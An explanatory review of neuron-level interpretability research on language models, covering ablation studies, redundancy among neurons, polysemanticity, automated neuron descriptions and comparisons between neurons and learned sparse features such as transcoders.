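*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models and found that masking as few as three neurons could wreck a whole model. In a model with 72 billion parameters, perplexity rose by up to 20 orders of magnitude. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The damage extended to every task tested, so these neurons are extremely important but not specialized. They may not carry much information either. Setting the enormous activations studied by Sun and colleagues to zero also crippled a model, but replacing them with their means did almost no harm.

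### Compensation after a lesion

By contrast, deleting a single neuron usually changes very little, sometimes because another part of the model takes over. *The Hydra Effect* reports that when researchers deleted one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated for part of the loss. A lesion then understates the layer's importance by the amount that later layers restore.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that often influence the same predictions. One group consists of six neurons, each in a different layer, that make the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". The model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" is "essential", but it changes to "crucial" without these neurons.

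The team measured the damage by the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the lesion, which is 0 if they are identical. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", deleting the six neurons gave a median of 4.99, while deleting six random neurons barely changed most predictions. They then deleted every possible combination of the six on 100 prompts. Some of the results were as follows:

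| Neurons deleted from the group | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest one and one other | 0.65 |
| The same two and a third | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

All six neurons would look unimportant if they were deleted one at a time, even the strongest, which can restore most of the group's effect by itself. The team had also deleted nearly all the other MLP neurons in the six layers, so those neurons could not compensate. In the intact model, losing one neuron might matter even less.

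Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, and it does not require any neuron to react to the lesion. Suppose that words with a vowel start 4 points behind other words and each of the six neurons adds 2 points. With all six neurons, the vowel words lead by 8 points, which gives them a probability of 99.97% if the model is choosing between these two options. Without one neuron, the lead is 6 points and the probability is still 99.8%. The probability drops to 88% without three neurons and to 2% without all six. Researchers would have to compare the remaining neurons' activations before and after the lesion to find out whether they also become more active.

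Some groups lack such backups. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, deleting a single neuron raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Larger models might have more redundancy, though the evidence is thin. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) deleted neurons associated with the agent of a sentence, the person or thing that performs the action. The effect was −9.4% in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and −0.8% in GPT-2 Medium (355 million). Deleting random neurons had almost no effect in either model. The difference could be because GPT-2 Medium has more redundancy, or because the method picked less relevant neurons there.

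### Mixed responses and changes in confidence

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, which makes them hard to label even if they matter. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons that detect particular two-word phrases. They tested 1,500 phrases and, for each one, picked the neuron that best separated text with the phrase from text without it. These neurons had a mean AUC of 0.988, meaning that a random text with the phrase activated the neuron more than a random text without it 98.8% of the time on average. But in a large collection of text, the passage that activated each neuron most contained its phrase in close to 0% of cases.

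The neurons therefore respond to the phrases, but they respond even more strongly to something else. This is nearly the reverse of the butterfly unit in AlexNet. The images that activated that unit most strongly almost all showed butterflies, but it missed many other butterfly images. Some of the neurons could still be coherent in a broader sense, for example if they respond to a topic in which the phrase is common.

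Other neurons change how confident the model is rather than which continuation it favours. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) credits their discovery to Stolfo and colleagues (2024), who replaced neurons' activations with their mean values. A neuron can change the model's confidence by scaling all the token scores up or down. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. Halving the scores changes the probabilities to 73% and 27%, but the first token is still more likely.

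Measuring lesions by accuracy would not detect this, since the top answer stays the same. Shilov and colleagues found a related case in two neurons that lower the probability of the word "fraction" and its plural. After "we could conceivably give", the model's top prediction was "fractions" with or without them, but deleting the two neurons raised its probability from 21% to 74%. Such neurons may be common, since a language model that the team used to sort the groups by function labeled 19.5% of them as suppressing particular tokens, although the team warns that these labels may be inaccurate. A list of passages that activate a neuron of this kind could also be misleading, because the neuron's main effect is to make a word less likely.

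### Testing written descriptions

To score a description, researchers give it to a second language model, called a simulator, which predicts the neuron's activation on each token of new text. They then compare the predictions with the real activations, for instance by calculating their correlation. Suppose a neuron's description is "names of months" and its activations on "the August presidential debate" are 0, 8, 4 and 0. If the simulator predicts 0, 10, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.87, so the description accounts for about 76% of the variation in the real activations, with the rest due to the neuron's unpredicted response to "presidential".

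Early descriptions were poor. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, those written by GPT-4 captured more than half of the variation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, or 1.7%. One way to get better descriptions is to write several for each neuron and keep the best. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used descriptions of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from an earlier project that did this. The project chose the best of 20 candidates by testing how well a simulator could predict activations from them.

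Even a description with a perfect score could be wrong about what the neuron does, and only an intervention can test that. Shilov and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2023), who found both kinds of error in generated explanations.

Arora and colleagues tested some descriptions of neurons by changing the neurons' activations. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons with a large estimated influence on the answer. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Then they multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top prediction in a way that matched the descriptions. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

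Changing a single "say a capital" neuron could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of 50 questions about state capitals.

The researchers had selected the neurons for their influence, so changing them was expected to affect the answer. The answers also changed in the predicted way, which supports the descriptions. But 23 hand-picked neurons are a favourable sample, and the team chose the multiplier for each group from a wide range. The results show that some descriptions are right about a neuron's function, but not how many.

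### Neurons or learned sparse features

Many researchers now measure learned features instead of neurons, usually because of superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) argue in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* that superposition undermines explanations of single neurons in image models too. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose one feature activates two neurons with values of 1 and 1, and another activates them with values of 1 and −1. There are only two features for two neurons, but the first neuron responds equally to both. In either case, directions would be better units than neurons.

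Sparse autoencoders are one way to find such directions. They rebuild a layer's activations, while a similar method, the transcoder, learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a few features at a time. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with neurons in several language models and found that transcoders had some clear advantages. For 75.6% of the two-word phrases, the passage that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase. Transcoder features were also easier to interpret than neurons across their full range of activations, though neurons did about as well at their highest activations. A prompt about the Russian word for "red" activated three polysemantic neurons in one model, and the transcoder combined neurons into features that responded only to red.

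The same study also provides some of the best evidence for continuing to use neurons as units of analysis. Many transcoder features were close copies of single neurons, and in the late layers of some models these copies accounted for over half of all feature activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting the contributions of the copies that matched a set of known arithmetic neurons reduced addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, while the other features examined had no strong effect.

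The remaining features often changed when a transcoder was retrained with only its random starting weights changed. Two transcoders with about 32,000 features each shared 9,800 of them, and 7,600 of these matched a neuron. Two with a million features each shared only 22,000. A feature that appears in just one run could still be real, since there may be many good ways to divide up the same activations, but it is a poor unit for measuring importance because another run might not produce it.

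Neurons are also part of the model itself, so lesioning one avoids the errors of a learned approximation. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how much these errors matter by replacing an MLP with either a transcoder or the MLP's own most active neurons. After they trained a simple linear correction for the neurons, the neurons kept the model's predictions closer to the original than the transcoder did. The transcoder reproduced the MLP's output more accurately, so part of what it had learned seems to make little difference to the model's predictions.

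Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoder features may have underestimated neurons. Arora and colleagues point out that these comparisons often used an MLP's outputs instead of the activations inside it. Only the activations pass through a function that acts on each neuron separately, which also makes the axes special in image classifiers with a ReLU. On a test of subject-verb agreement, switching to the activations reduced the number of units needed by a factor of about 100. When the researchers also used a better method to estimate each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb almost completely. Sparse autoencoder features required a similar number, though the test used simple sentences built from templates.

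Nobody has yet shown that small groups of neurons can explain most of a language model's predictions. Shilov and colleagues searched for groups of up to 128 neurons that were both necessary for a prediction and sufficient to replace the rest of the MLP in at least one layer. They found such a group for 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. When they required a single group to do this for at least 12 layers at once, the share fell to 3.3%. Their search could have missed many groups, partly because it considered only the last token of each prompt.
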